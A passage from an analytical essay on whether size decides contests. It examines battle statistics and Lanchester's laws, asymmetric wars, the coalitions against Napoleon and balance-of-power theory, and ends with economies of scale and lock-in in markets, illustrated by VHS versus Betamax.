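Clark's finding about the twentieth century fits Yigit's figures. In the two world wars, attackers with at least 1.5 men per defender won 67% of their battles, and other attackers won 40%. In the wars before 1914, the figures were 63% and 54%. Harrison argues that numbers decide the outcome once armies can suffer a great defeat without collapsing. This would explain such a change, though Harrison dates its beginning to Napoleon's time.

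### Counting small engagements

Hickman tried to correct historians' habit of studying only famous battles. He used a reference book that lists 1,159 engagements between France and its enemies, including sieges, raids and skirmishes, and kept the 945 with troop numbers for both sides. He then estimated how six factors changed the odds of a French victory.

The coefficient for force ratio is 0.26, so each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the odds of a French victory by $e^{0.26}$, or about 1.3. The coefficient for Napoleon's presence as commander is 1.61, which multiplies the odds by five. If France had an even chance against an equal enemy, outnumbering that enemy two to one would raise its chance to 56%, and three to one would raise it to 63%. Napoleon's presence, with equal numbers, would raise it to 83%. By this estimate, his presence helped as much as raising the force ratio from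 1 to about 7. Some of that may be due to his soldiers, since he usually led France's main army.

The coefficient for numbers is six times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the pseudo R-square of the whole model is only 0.07, on a scale where 0 means that the six factors predict results no better than the overall frequency of victory does, and 1 means that they predict every result perfectly. Knowing the numbers, the place, the period and whether Napoleon was in command therefore helps little in predicting who would win a particular engagement.

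A more basic problem is that Hickman's paper defines the force ratio in two opposite ways. In the methods section it is enemy soldiers divided by French soldiers, and in the findings section it is French divided by enemy. The average ratio was 4.2 in French victories and 1.3 in French defeats. Under the second definition, France had a larger numerical advantage in the battles it won than in those it lost, but under the first it was more heavily outnumbered in its victories, which would reverse the conclusion.

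Hickman probably used the second definition. Only this definition fits his interpretation, and it agrees with Yigit's figures for 1805 to 1815, when attackers with at least 1.5 men per defender won seven of eight battles and attackers without a numerical lead won two of ten. Hickman also reports that larger armies suffered relatively higher casualties, but his description of how he compared the two sides' losses is too unclear to settle which side lost more.

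Using a plain ratio may also make troop numbers look less important than they were. When an army outnumbered two to one doubles in size, its ratio rises from 0.5 to 1. When an army with ten times its enemy's numbers doubles, its ratio rises from 10 to 20, which is twenty times as big a change in the model. A few very uneven skirmishes could therefore pull the coefficient towards zero.

Weaker sides have less choice about fighting small engagements than major battles. Before a major battle, both commanders have often had days to march away, so a smaller army that fights tends to have some reason for confidence. A patrol that runs into a whole regiment has no such choice. Lists that include small actions should therefore contain more uneven fights and more losers that had not chosen to fight, both of which make an advantage of size easier to detect. A study by Lenk and colleagues, which Hickman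 cites, used only major battles of Napoleon's armies, 143 in all, and found that the French tended to beat larger armies.

Small engagements don't all favour the larger side, however. They include sieges, in which a few men behind walls can hold off many.

### Do losses follow the square law?

The best-known evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, a Pacific island where 73,000 American troops fought about 21,500 Japanese in February and March 1945. In 1954 J. H. Engel used the law to calculate how many Americans should still have been fighting each day, and the results closely matched the actual numbers. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, repeated the calculation by computer with billions of combinations of values. The best-fitting version of the square law had an R-squared of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match.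 It implied that each Japanese soldier put about five times as many enemies out of action per day as each American did.

Many other equations fit almost as well, so this result is weaker support than it looks. Stymfal's R-squared was 0.90 for the linear law and 0.94 for a rule under which each side's losses depend only on its own size. A wide range of intermediate formulas had values above 0.99.

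Fitting one battle's curve is a weak test of the law. Engel and Stymfal took the American landings and reinforcements as given, so the equations only had to reproduce a gradual decline, and both men could adjust two hitting rates to improve the fit. Johnson points out that Engel also tested the law on the same data he had used to set those rates. Nobody has daily figures for Japanese losses, so the Japanese curve could take almost any shape between its known start and end.

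A single battle also has only one pair of starting armies. The square law predicts what would happen with different numbers, but Iwo Jima can't show how many Americans would have fallen if twice as many Japanese had defended the island. The number of Japanese declined during the battle, so anything else that declined over those weeks, such as the intensity of the fighting, could produce the same curve. Stymfal calculated the Japanese hitting rate separately for each day and found that it varied widely, although under the square law it should be constant.

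The square law has done poorly in campaigns with daily records for both sides, which allow a better test. Jerome Bracken studied the first ten days of the German Ardennes offensive of 1944–45 and found that the linear law fitted best. Ronald Fricker used the whole campaign, added air attacks, and found that none of the basic laws fitted. For the 1943 battle of Kursk between German and Soviet forces, one analyst preferred the linear law, and another found that the rule based on a side's own size did better than either of Lanchester's. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes compared the two campaigns in 2004 and concluded that no basic law fitted well or consistently beat the others.

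Dean Hartley and Robert Helmbold tested the square law on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. The law fitted better when they split the campaign into three battles, but so did the assumption that each side lost a constant number of men a day. They considered the law neither proved nor disproved. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed…* lists nine tests since 1975, none of which established the square law, and concludes that the equations do not apply to ground combat. The institute promotes its own model of combat and built the data sets behind all nine tests, but other analysts ran eight of them independently and without its knowledge.

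### Comparing losses across battles

Willard took a different approach that avoids the problem of having only one pair of armies. For each battle he compared the ratio of the two sides' losses with the ratio of their starting numbers:

$$\log\frac{\text{blue losses}}{\text{red losses}} = \log E + \gamma\,\log\frac{R_0}{B_0}$$

Here $E$ allows for a general difference in effectiveness, and the slope $\gamma$ measures how losses vary with numbers. Under the square law, an army twice as large as its enemy should lose half as many men, so $\gamma$ should be 1. Under the linear law, both sides should lose the same number of men whatever their sizes, so $\gamma$ should be 0. If each side loses a fixed share of its own men, $\gamma$ should be −1.

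Willard expected a value between 0 and 1, but he got values from −0.27 to −0.87, mostly around −0.5, depending on how he divided the battles. Helmbold got −0.37 from 92 battles, and Fain got −0.59 from the 60 Italian engagements. Johnson got −0.91 from 157 mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center, where lasers and radio equipment record every hit.

At a slope of −0.5, an army with twice its enemy's numbers loses about 1.4 times as many men as the enemy. It still loses a smaller share of its force than the enemy does, so the force ratio shifts further in its favor during the battle, but by much less than the square law predicts.

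The slope also implies a value for returns to scale. The algebra that produced the square law makes an army's strength proportional to its numbers raised to the power $1+\gamma$. That power is 2 when $\gamma$ is 1 and one half when $\gamma$ is −0.5. In the second case, returns would be diminishing, because doubling an army would add only 41% to its strength.

Willard's method could produce a negative slope even if extra men were as valuable as Lanchester thought, because an outnumbered army that chooses to fight is likely to have better troops or a stronger position. Suppose the square law is correct, and armies outnumbered two to one fight only when each of their men is three times as effective as an enemy. The larger army would then lose 1.5 times as many men as the smaller, which corresponds to a slope of −0.59.

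A calculation by Fain supports this explanation. She replaced the number of men with a score for "combat power", which took account of weapons, terrain, weather, defensive positions and, where records allowed, training, morale and leadership. The slope changed from −0.59 to 0.47, which is between the values for the linear and square laws. The correlation was still only 0.30. The scores also involve judgement, and analysts who know that a unit fought well may rate its morale more highly.

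### Why numbers predict so poorly

Cover can outweigh a large lead in numbers. In Fain's engagements, defenders in fortified positions put attackers out of action at almost three times the attackers' rate against them. The defenders could see the attackers while their own exact positions stayed hidden. At Shuri on Okinawa in 1945, one attack by 15,840 men on 3,000 defenders failed. But Fain's attackers seemed to have the higher rate against positions that defenders had prepared less thoroughly or set up in haste.

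Cover and enemy fire also affect how many soldiers are shooting. Soldiers who are keeping their heads down can't aim, even if they are unhurt. Johnson thinks this effect, called suppression, is the main reason the square law failed in the training battles. Lanchester's equations treat every survivor as fully effective, so they overestimate the strength of a large force that a smaller one has pinned down.

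Better forces can defeat much larger ones. At Plassey in 1757, according to Yigit's figures, 50,050 Bengali attackers lost to 2,975 men under British command. In the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, attackers who outnumbered the defenders won three of 14 battles, while attackers with fewer men won 11 of 15. Yigit attributes this to Israeli air power, discipline and tactics. In the American Civil War, by contrast, attackers who did not outnumber the defenders won only two of 14 battles. Combining such different wars in one set of statistics obscures most of the factors that decided them.

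Yigit treats battles such as those of 1973 as biased exceptions and argues that force ratio works well without them. That claim is hard to test, because almost any defeat of a larger army has some special explanation. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Doctrine*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted theories of military success into those based on numbers, technology and how commanders use their forces, and a head count measures only the first of these.

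A large army may also be unable to use all its men. On Iwo Jima, the Americans had to send part of their force south against Mount Suribachi for the first four days. Stymfal notes that this did not harm the attack in the north, because the front there had no room for more troops. Herbert Weiss found a similar limit in the American Civil War. In small battles, losses varied with numbers roughly as the square law predicts. But in battles with more than 15,000 troops on both sides, the larger army tended to lose more men than the smaller. Weiss suggested that as a force grows, it becomes an easier target and its firepower rises more and more slowly.

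Finally, these records omit many of the most hopeless contests because outnumbered commanders often decline battle. As Yigit observes, a battle usually takes place only if both sides think they have some chance. Commanders also gather extra troops before they attack a strong position, which is partly why attackers had more men than defenders in 399 of the 543 battles. A high force ratio therefore often indicates a difficult target, and the 68% success rate of attackers with a three-to-one advantage probably understates how much the extra men helped.

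## Wars between states and the coalitions against Napoleon

A state that loses a battle can raise another army. Rome lost perhaps 50,000 men to Hannibal at Cannae in 216 BC, but it could keep recruiting in Italy and Hannibal could not, and fourteen years later Rome had nearly won the war. Population, harvests, factories and credit matter little in a single battle, but they have time to affect the outcome of a long war. Similarly, in the gambler's ruin model, a small advantage in each fight becomes a large one over many fights.

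A war can also end before total resources matter. Austria still had millions of people to draw on when it made peace with Napoleon in December 1805, but it had lost an army in Bavaria and then its capital, and its Russian allies were going home.

### How often the stronger state wins

Stronger states have won most of their wars against much weaker enemies, though less and less often. The political scientist Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, counted 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003, of which the strong side won 71.5%. Leaving out two wars that began after 2000, the record by half-century is:

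| Period | Wars | Strong side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 49% |

Arreguin-Toft measures a state's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the stronger side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and includes a war only if the halved figure is still at least five times the weaker side's. Multiplying makes a lead look larger than it is. If a state has 3.2 times its enemy's population and 3.2 times its soldiers, its product is ten times as large, and the war just qualifies. In the Vietnam War, the United States had about ten times as many people and ten times as many soldiers as North Vietnam, a ratio of 49 to one after halving.

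Part of the decline comes from how the wars were scored. An earlier article with the same title, by Arreguín-Toft (2001), counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side, and only recent wars can be unfinished. Forty-three wars is also a small sample, so the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 64%. Even so, the fall from 30 wins in 34 wars to 21 in 43 is too large to attribute to chance.

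Arreguín-Toft attributes the trend to strategy. A direct strategy aims at the enemy's armed forces. An indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare or terrorising or bombing civilians, aims at the enemy's will to continue. If both sides use the same kind of strategy, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage. If they use different kinds, the war drags on and the stronger side's public or leaders lose patience. The stronger side won 76% of wars in which the strategies matched and 37% of those in which they did not. Wars with mismatched strategies lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for the others.

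But strategy accounts for little of the decline in the strong side's success. The strong side won 76% of wars with matched strategies and 37% of those with mismatched ones. The share of mismatched wars rose from 6% in the first half-century to 22% in the last, which would have lowered the strong side's overall win rate from 74% to 67%, but the actual fall was 39 percentage points. The scoring also slightly favours the theory, because a bombing campaign counts as indirect only if it killed civilians and continued after there was good reason to think it wasn't working.

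Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that a weak state fights for survival while a strong one has much less at stake, so the strong one gives up sooner. His argument fits the American withdrawal from Vietnam, and it resembles Hirshleifer's case of two equal sides that value a prize differently. But it can't easily explain a trend, since the difference in stakes should have been as large in 1850 as in 1950. Leaders of strong states also persuade themselves that remote wars are vital. Before the South African War of 1899–1902, British leaders reasoned that the empire depended on India, India on the sea route past the Cape, and the Cape on subduing two small Boer republics inland.

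Other possible explanations include nationalism, the spread of modern small arms, and support from a rival superpower. All of these grew stronger after 1945, so their effects are hard to separate. A strong state with enough time can sometimes remove whatever protects a weaker enemy. Russia fought the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus from 1830 to 1859 and repeatedly lost columns to ambushes in the beech forests of Chechnya. It eventually cut down the forests and brought in heavy artillery.

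Who starts a war also affects who wins it. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies won 93% of the wars they started between 1816 and the late twentieth century, compared with 60% for dictatorships. When attacked, democracies won 63% and dictatorships 34%. Reiter and Stam think that soldiers from democracies fight better, and that elected leaders take more care to start only wars they can win. They have reason to be careful because, as Harrison notes, leaders are more likely to lose office after a defeat in a democracy. The 93% comes from only about fifteen cases, and must partly reflect the choice of opponent rather than strength.

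### Gross and net resources

The usual measures of national strength do not predict the winners of wars well. In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle compared several of them, including population, national output and the number of soldiers, and found that the best predicted the winner of twentieth-century wars only a little over 60% of the time. He puts more weight on how armies use their forces. Since about 1917, skilled armies have survived modern firepower by dispersing, using cover, and moving in small groups while others fire at the enemy to keep them from shooting back. An army that can't do this suffers heavy losses however large it is.

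Political scientists most often measure a state's power with a composite index that averages its shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel, energy use, soldiers and military spending. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested how well the ratio between two states' scores predicted the outcomes of disputes that involved the threat or use of force. It was barely better than random guessing. When they used machine-learning methods to find the most predictive combination of the same underlying data, the result was about ten times better. Material resources therefore do help predict who will prevail, but averaging the six shares loses most of that information. Most of these disputes end without a winner, which makes them harder to predict than wars.

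Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such measures count everything a state has without subtracting what it needs to feed, police and administer its people. A poor and populous country may have a huge output but little left over for a war. To estimate what is left, Beckley multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person. By Angus Maddison's estimates for 1870, China's output was nearly twice Britain's, but its output per person was only a sixth as high. Beckley's measure therefore makes Britain about three times as strong, which fits its victories over China in the two Opium Wars much better than GDP alone does. Beckley also found that this measure matched the winners of wars and disputes more often than GDP or the composite index did.

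The formula is crude because it gives the lower score to the more populous of two countries with the same output, although people can also be soldiers. It also ignores distance. The Russian Empire had about three times Japan's population when they went to war in 1904, but had to supply its army in Manchuria along thousands of kilometres of mostly single-track railway. In *The Deficiency of Disparity*, Steinback and Childs (2023) treat that war and the recent wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine as cases in which an outmatched side won or forced a stalemate, and attribute much of this to limits on how far a great power can project its strength.

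The Second World War is the standard example of total resources deciding a long war. In 1940 Germany beat France in six weeks, before the larger combined population and output of France, Britain and their empires could matter. By 1942 the war had lasted long enough, and spread far enough, for output to count. According to figures in *The Economics of World War II* (1998), edited by Mark Harrison, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together produced more than twice as much that year as Germany, Italy and Japan. By 1944 they produced more than three times as much. Between 1942 and 1944 the Allies built more than four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns as the Axis, and more than twice as many combat aircraft.

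Output was not the only thing that mattered even here. Germany had occupied so much of the Soviet Union by 1942 that Soviet output was only about two thirds of Germany's, yet Soviet factories built far more tanks and aircraft that year. They concentrated on a few standard designs, and the state cut civilian consumption to a level that had helped bring down the tsar in 1917. American aid made up for some of the shortfall. On the eastern front, then, the side with the smaller economy made the greater effort, as in Hirshleifer's paradox of power, though the Allied coalition as a whole had the larger economy.

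### The enemies of France, 1792–1815

France was at war with one coalition or another for most of the years from 1792 to 1815. Around 1800 it had about 29 million people, while Russia, the Austrian empire, Britain with Ireland, and Prussia together had about 85 million. France nevertheless defeated five coalitions before losing to a sixth.

The First Coalition nearly surrounded France. Austria and Prussia invaded in 1792, and Britain, Spain, the Dutch Republic and Sardinia joined them the next year. The revolutionary government responded with mass conscription in August 1793, and by 1794 it had around 750,000 men under arms, more than any of its enemies. Prussia took a British subsidy to fight on the Rhine but did very little there because it was dividing Poland with Russia and Austria. Prussia made peace in April 1795 and Spain in July, while Austria fought on until 1797.

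A second coalition broke up in much the same way. Russia quarrelled with Austria and withdrew after one year of campaigning. Austria then fought alone, and Napoleon and his generals beat it in 1800.

In all these years Austria, Prussia and Russia were never at war with France at the same time. The troop numbers in the main battles that followed, which are round figures from varying estimates, show how much of the coalition's paper strength was somewhere else:

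| Battle | French side | Opponents | Continental powers absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austerlitz, 1805 | 73,000 | 85,000 Austrians and Russians | Prussia |
| Jena and Auerstedt, 1806 | 120,000 | 115,000 Prussians and Saxons | Austria, Russia |
| Friedland, 1807 | 80,000 | 60,000 Russians | Austria, most of Prussia |
| Wagram, 1809 | 170,000 | 140,000 Austrians | Prussia, Russia |
| Leipzig, 1813 | 195,000 | 360,000 from all three powers and Sweden | None |
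| Waterloo, 1815 | 73,000 | 118,000 British, Dutch, Germans and Prussians | Austria, Russia |

France won the first four battles and lost the last two. Austerlitz was the only victory in which it faced a larger army, and that army was only slightly larger.

The campaign of 1805 shows how this happened. Austria sent about 70,000 men into Bavaria without waiting for the Russian army marching to join them. Napoleon brought some 200,000 from the Channel coast, got behind the Austrians at Ulm, and had captured most of them by late October. The Russians arrived too late to help and retreated. Prussia had agreed to enter the war unless Napoleon accepted its terms, and sent an envoy, Count Haugwitz, to deliver them. Haugwitz reached Napoleon's headquarters a few days before the battle of Austerlitz. After Napoleon won it, Haugwitz signed an alliance with France instead.

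Ten months later Prussia went to war anyway, with Austria beaten and the Russians again too far away to help. It lost its army in a day and most of its fortresses within weeks. Russia then fought on almost alone until Friedland. The French gained the advantage that Lanchester's arithmetic gives to a side that meets its enemies in turn, but this was not the only reason they won. At Auerstedt 27,000 French soldiers under Marshal Davout beat about 60,000 Prussians.

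Bad luck and slow roads partly explain the allies' timing, but the allies also had reasons to hold back. Each hoped the others would do the hardest fighting, and Austria and Prussia feared each other's gains in Germany nearly as much as they feared France. Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay's statistical model of modern wars, described in PoliSciData's *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*, allows for such free riding and rivalry between partners.

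France grew through its victories, and by 1812 Napoleon's empire had about 44 million inhabitants, not counting its satellite kingdoms. Around 600,000 men invaded Russia that year, roughly half of them from outside France. They included 30,000 Austrians and 20,000 Prussians, whose governments had fought Napoleon before and would soon fight him again.

### What changed by 1813

The invasion destroyed that army. Perhaps 100,000 men came back. Napoleon quickly rebuilt its numbers and had over 400,000 men in Germany by August 1813, but many were teenage conscripts. He could not replace the horses, so he had too little cavalry to turn his two victories over the Russians and Prussians in May 1813 into routs.

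France lost men more steadily in Spain. Napoleon had put his brother on the Spanish throne in 1808, and since then Spanish guerrillas, Spanish and Portuguese regulars, and a British army under Wellington had tied down 200,000 French troops or more. Estimates of French losses there reach 250,000 men over six years. In June 1813 Wellington's 80,000 men beat about 60,000 French troops at Vitoria, in the north, and the French position in Spain collapsed.

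Napoleon's disaster in Russia also made his unwilling allies reconsider their support for him. A treaty signed in 1808 had limited Prussia's army to 42,000 men. Prussia changed sides in March 1813 and had about 270,000 men under arms by August, out of a population of some five million. Austria offered to mediate during a summer truce, then joined the coalition in August when Napoleon would not accept its terms.

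British money helped keep the allied armies in the field. John Sherwig's *Guineas and Gunpowder* (1969) puts Britain's subsidies to its allies between 1793 and 1815 at nearly £66 million. Money alone had not made earlier coalitions work. Prussia's army stayed idle in 1794 despite a British subsidy. The treaties of June 1813 set more exact terms. Russia was to get £1,333,334 for keeping 160,000 men in the field and Prussia £666,666 for 80,000, or about £8.33 a soldier in each case, and neither was to make peace separately. Paying members according to their effort is one remedy for free riding in Nitzan and Ueda's models, and troop numbers are easier to measure than most kinds of effort.

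In July, the allies also agreed on a plan at Trachenberg in Silesia. They would form three armies, each with contingents from more than one country so that no government could easily take its troops home. Any army that met Napoleon in person would retreat, while the other two attacked his marshals. The allies had about 500,000 men to his 400,000 or so. That was a clear but not overwhelming advantage, and they didn't want to risk it on one battle against the best general in Europe.

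It worked well. Between 23 August and 6 September the allies beat four separate French forces, at Grossbeeren, on the Katzbach river, at Kulm and at Dennewitz. The main allied army broke the rule once, by fighting Napoleon at Dresden, and lost. By October he had marched back and forth across Saxony for two months without a decisive victory, and the three armies closed in on him at Leipzig. Bavaria had changed sides the week before, and several thousand of his Saxon troops went over to the allies during the battle. Once France began to lose, much of the strength it had gained by conquest disappeared or turned against it.

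Napoleon could still win when he managed to divide the coalition's forces. In February 1814, with about 30,000 men, he beat the scattered parts of a Prussian and Russian army of over 50,000 four times in six days. The four main allies responded in March with a treaty at Chaumont, in which each agreed to keep 150,000 men in the field and Britain agreed to pay the others £5 million that year. Paris fell at the end of the month. At Waterloo the next year, 73,000 French faced 68,000 men under Wellington. Napoleon had beaten the Prussians two days before, but they had retreated towards Wellington, and about 50,000 of them arrived during the afternoon and evening.

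No one can rerun 1813 without the subsidies, or without the Russian winter, so the weight of each cause remains a matter of judgement. The historian Paul Schroeder stressed distrust of Napoleon, which a count of soldiers does not capture. For years most European governments had been willing to live under French leadership and share its profits, but Napoleon broke so many agreements that by 1813 they no longer believed any peace with him would last.

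### Do weaker states unite against the strongest?

Balance-of-power theory holds that states tend to engage in *balancing*, in which weaker actors join forces against the strongest one. No authority stands above states, so one that becomes dominant can do as it likes with the rest. The others should foresee this and combine in time to prevent it. If the theory is right, balancing restrains the tendency of winners to grow.

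Modern Europe is the best evidence for the theory that states form coalitions against the strongest power. In the blog series *Collections*, Devereaux, a historian of the ancient world, traces shifting coalitions against the Habsburgs in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, then France, Britain, France again, and Germany. None of these powers conquered the continent for good. But Europe is only one system of states, and scholars built the theory largely on its history, so that history is a weak test of it.

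In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) compiled eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, mostly from outside modern Europe. They concluded that the record does not fit any theory in which systems of states tend towards balance. A companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), ranges from Assyria to East Asia. In several of the cases, one state ended up dominating or absorbing all the others.

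As in the wars against France, states left the effort of resisting the leading state to each other, and often could not tell in time which neighbour was the real danger. Copying a successful rival's army or tax system would also have threatened powerful people at home. Wohlforth and colleagues add that how much conquest strengthens the leading state depends on whether it can govern what it takes. A conqueror that can tax and conscript its new subjects is stronger for the next war, but one that can only plunder them, or must leave a garrison in every town, may not be.

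Qin, one of seven large states in China in the third century BC, met that condition. Its officials registered households, collected taxes and drafted soldiers directly. Its rivals formed alliances against it several times, but Qin bribed or threatened members into leaving, and between 230 and 221 BC it conquered all six. Hui (2005) compares this with early modern Europe and argues that similar processes led to opposite results, so checks and balances were not inevitable in Europe. Qin's empire fell apart within fifteen years, though the next dynasty soon reunited most of it.

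Devereaux's example is Rome, which defeated a coalition of Samnites, Etruscans and Gauls in the war of 298–290 BC. The Greek cities of southern Italy then brought in King Pyrrhus, who lost too. Once a coalition like this has failed, the weaker states have no reason to keep resisting, and their safest course is to support the leading state and keep some independence as its clients. They can turn against it just as fast. When the Assyrian empire faltered in the late seventh century BC, its subjects and tributaries turned on it nearly all at once, as Napoleon's German allies did to him in 1813.

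*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a Duck of Minerva blog post about a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the strong versions of the theory don't hold up against the evidence. A weaker version may survive if it claims only that states feel pressure to balance, not that a balance results. That version is defensible, but it gives little assurance that anyone will stop a leading state in time.

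The theory also has difficulty explaining the United States since 1991. Devereaux counted six close American allies among the other nine largest economies in 2023, while China still had the one ally it had in 1953, North Korea. He suggests that conquest is no longer profitable. When wealth consisted of land and peasants, a successful war could enrich a state faster than investment at home, so everyone had reason to fear the strongest neighbour. A war for a factory costs more than building one, and will probably destroy it. Distance may also matter, since an ocean separates the United States from most of the states that might balance against it. Intentions seem to matter as well as strength. Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study with their better measure of power and found conflict most likely when the state that benefits least from the existing arrangement is also much stronger.

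### The falling number of independent polities

The number of independent political units has fallen over the very long run, as we would expect if winners absorbed losers often enough. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that the world had around 600,000 units in 1000 BC, most of them single villages, and 157 in his own day. He expected the trend to end in a world state. Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

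The early figure is an informed guess. Carneiro divided a rough estimate of population by a typical community size. Even the later counts depend on definitions. Before Napoleon, Germany had some 300 territories with many of the powers of a state, all under one emperor, so it can be counted as 300 states or as one. A falling number also doesn't show that the larger side won. Some units merged through marriage or by agreement, and others disappeared because a distant empire partitioned a continent.

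The trend toward fewer states has reversed, which is a more serious problem for any law of concentration. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because the European empires broke up. Conquest has also become rare. Tanisha Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), counted 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 lost their independence, 50 of them by violence, but hardly any of the violent cases came after 1945. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition of more than thirty countries drove it out within seven months.

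## Firms and coalitions of firms

States now rarely grow by conquest, but firms still take over their rivals by buying them or winning their customers. Sales are usually the most important measure of a firm's size, because the cost per item tends to fall as sales rise.

### How size helps a firm

Suppose a product costs 100 million to develop, however many people buy it, and each copy costs another 20 to make. A firm with 1 million buyers must recover 100 of the development cost from each, so it breaks even at a price of 120. A firm with 10 million buyers must recover only 10 from each, so it breaks even at 30. If both firms charge 50, the larger earns 200 million and the smaller loses 70 million, so only the larger can easily pay to develop another product. Economists call this fall in unit cost an *economy of scale*. The fall gets smaller as firms grow. A firm with 100 million buyers breaks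 even at 21, only 9 less than the firm with 10 million.

Experience also cuts costs. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the number built doubled. At that rate, a factory that has built ten times as many aircraft as its rival needs less than half as much labour for each one. The rival can catch up faster if it hires away experienced workers.

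Some products become more useful to each user as more people use them, which is called a *network effect*. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which benefits when connecting railways use the same track gauge.

Large firms may also be able to raise money more cheaply. Hoffman (2026), in *AI revives the conglomerate*, gives this as a reason why Big Tech companies have spread into so many businesses. Larger reserves also help a firm outlast a rival in a price war. If two firms each lose 10 million a month, and one has 300 million in reserve while the other has 100 million, the poorer firm runs out of money after ten months. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes such a war as a bet that the survivor can charge monopoly prices afterwards.

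But a firm that sells below cost loses more the more it sells. If the richer firm has three times its rival's money but also three times its sales, it loses 30 million a month while the rival loses 10 million, and both run out of money at the same time. The economist John McGee made this objection in a 1958 study of Standard Oil, which controlled about 90% of US oil refining at its peak. The blog post *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* (Third Bit, 2026) lists price cuts meant to ruin competitors among the company's methods, along with secret railroad rebates and takeovers. McGee, however, concluded from the trial record that Standard Oil had mostly bought its rivals, which was cheaper than ruining them.

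### Early luck and lock-in

If size helps a firm this much, a small early lead could decide a whole market. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the economist Alfred Marshall suspected this in 1890 but could not say which of several similar firms would get ahead. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, addressed this problem by letting chance determine which one gets ahead.

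In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology improves as more people adopt it. For a buyer who prefers A, the two are worth

$$a + r\,n_A \quad\text{and}\quad b + r\,n_B$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers who have already chosen each one, $r$ is the value that each of them adds, and $a$ is larger than $b$. This buyer gives up on A only when B's lead, $n_B - n_A$, is greater than $(a-b)/r$.

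Suppose that a technology is worth 10 more to buyers who prefer it, and 1 more to every buyer for each earlier adopter. While neither technology leads by more than 10 adopters, buyers choose the one they prefer, and the lead goes up and down at random like a player's winnings in the coin game. Once one technology leads by 11, everyone chooses it, including those who prefer the other, and the lead can only grow. Arthur calls this *lock-in*. In this example it happens after 121 buyers on average. If earlier adopters added no value, the two market shares would settle close to half each.

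Chance matters much less when one technology is clearly more popular. B takes the market 29% of the time if 52% of buyers naturally prefer A, but only about 1% of the time if 60% do.

The winning technology can also be the worse one in the long run. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every ten users, while B is worth 4 at first and gains 3 with every ten. Every buyer chooses A. After 100 buyers, A is worth 20, and B would have been worth 34 if they had all chosen it, but the first person to switch would get only 4. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in the 1990s that B's owner would have good reason to give it away to early users and make the money back later. They doubted that many important markets had locked in a clearly inferior product. Their objection is weaker when nobody owns the better technology, or when its owner can't afford the early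 losses.

### VHS and Betamax

The best-known example of lock-in is the victory of VHS over Betamax. Both were home video formats, and recorders made for one could not play the other's tapes. IIASA, the research institute that issued the first version of Arthur's paper, describes Betamax as technologically better. But in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992) found that neither format kept an advantage in features, price or picture quality for long. They credit VHS's victory to how each format's owner treated its allies.

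Sony released Betamax in 1975, more than a year before JVC, a much smaller Japanese company, had VHS ready. It began preparing its factories before it asked other firms to adopt the format, so it could no longer change the design cheaply to suit them. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused. It also didn't want to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names.

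JVC, by contrast, supplied finished machines to partners who could not yet make them and let partners help improve the format. By the end of 1976 it had signed up Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and its own parent company, Matsushita, which had about ten times JVC's sales. The main members of the two alliances were then almost equal in size, with 26.6% of the world's colour television sales on the VHS side and 25.8% on the Betamax side. But JVC kept recruiting, especially in Europe, and by 1983–84 its alliance had 40 firms to Sony's 12.

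The alliance also improved the product. In February 1977 the American company RCA told Matsushita that it wanted a machine that could record a whole football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and doubled the recording time to four hours within two months. Sony did not match this until March 1979. RCA cut its prices in August 1977, and Zenith, which sold Sony's machines in the United States, complained that it was paying $100 more per machine than RCA paid for VHS machines. In 1978 the VHS group could make 126,000 machines a month and the Betamax group 65,000.

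| Year | Betamax machines made | VHS machines made | VHS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 175,000 | 110,000 | 39% |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 60% |
| 1980 | 1.5 million | 2.9 million | 66% |
| 1982 | 3.7 million | 9.4 million | 72% |
| 1984 | 6.0 million | 23.5 million | 80% |
| 1986 | 1.1 million | 29.6 million | 96% |

The network effect came late. In the late 1970s, three quarters of American video recorder owners bought no recorded films, so it hardly mattered to them which format their neighbours used. Sales and rentals of recorded tapes then doubled every year from 1982 to 1986. Shops stocked mostly VHS tapes, which led new buyers to choose VHS, and Betamax collapsed after 1984. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won eventually even without recorded tapes.

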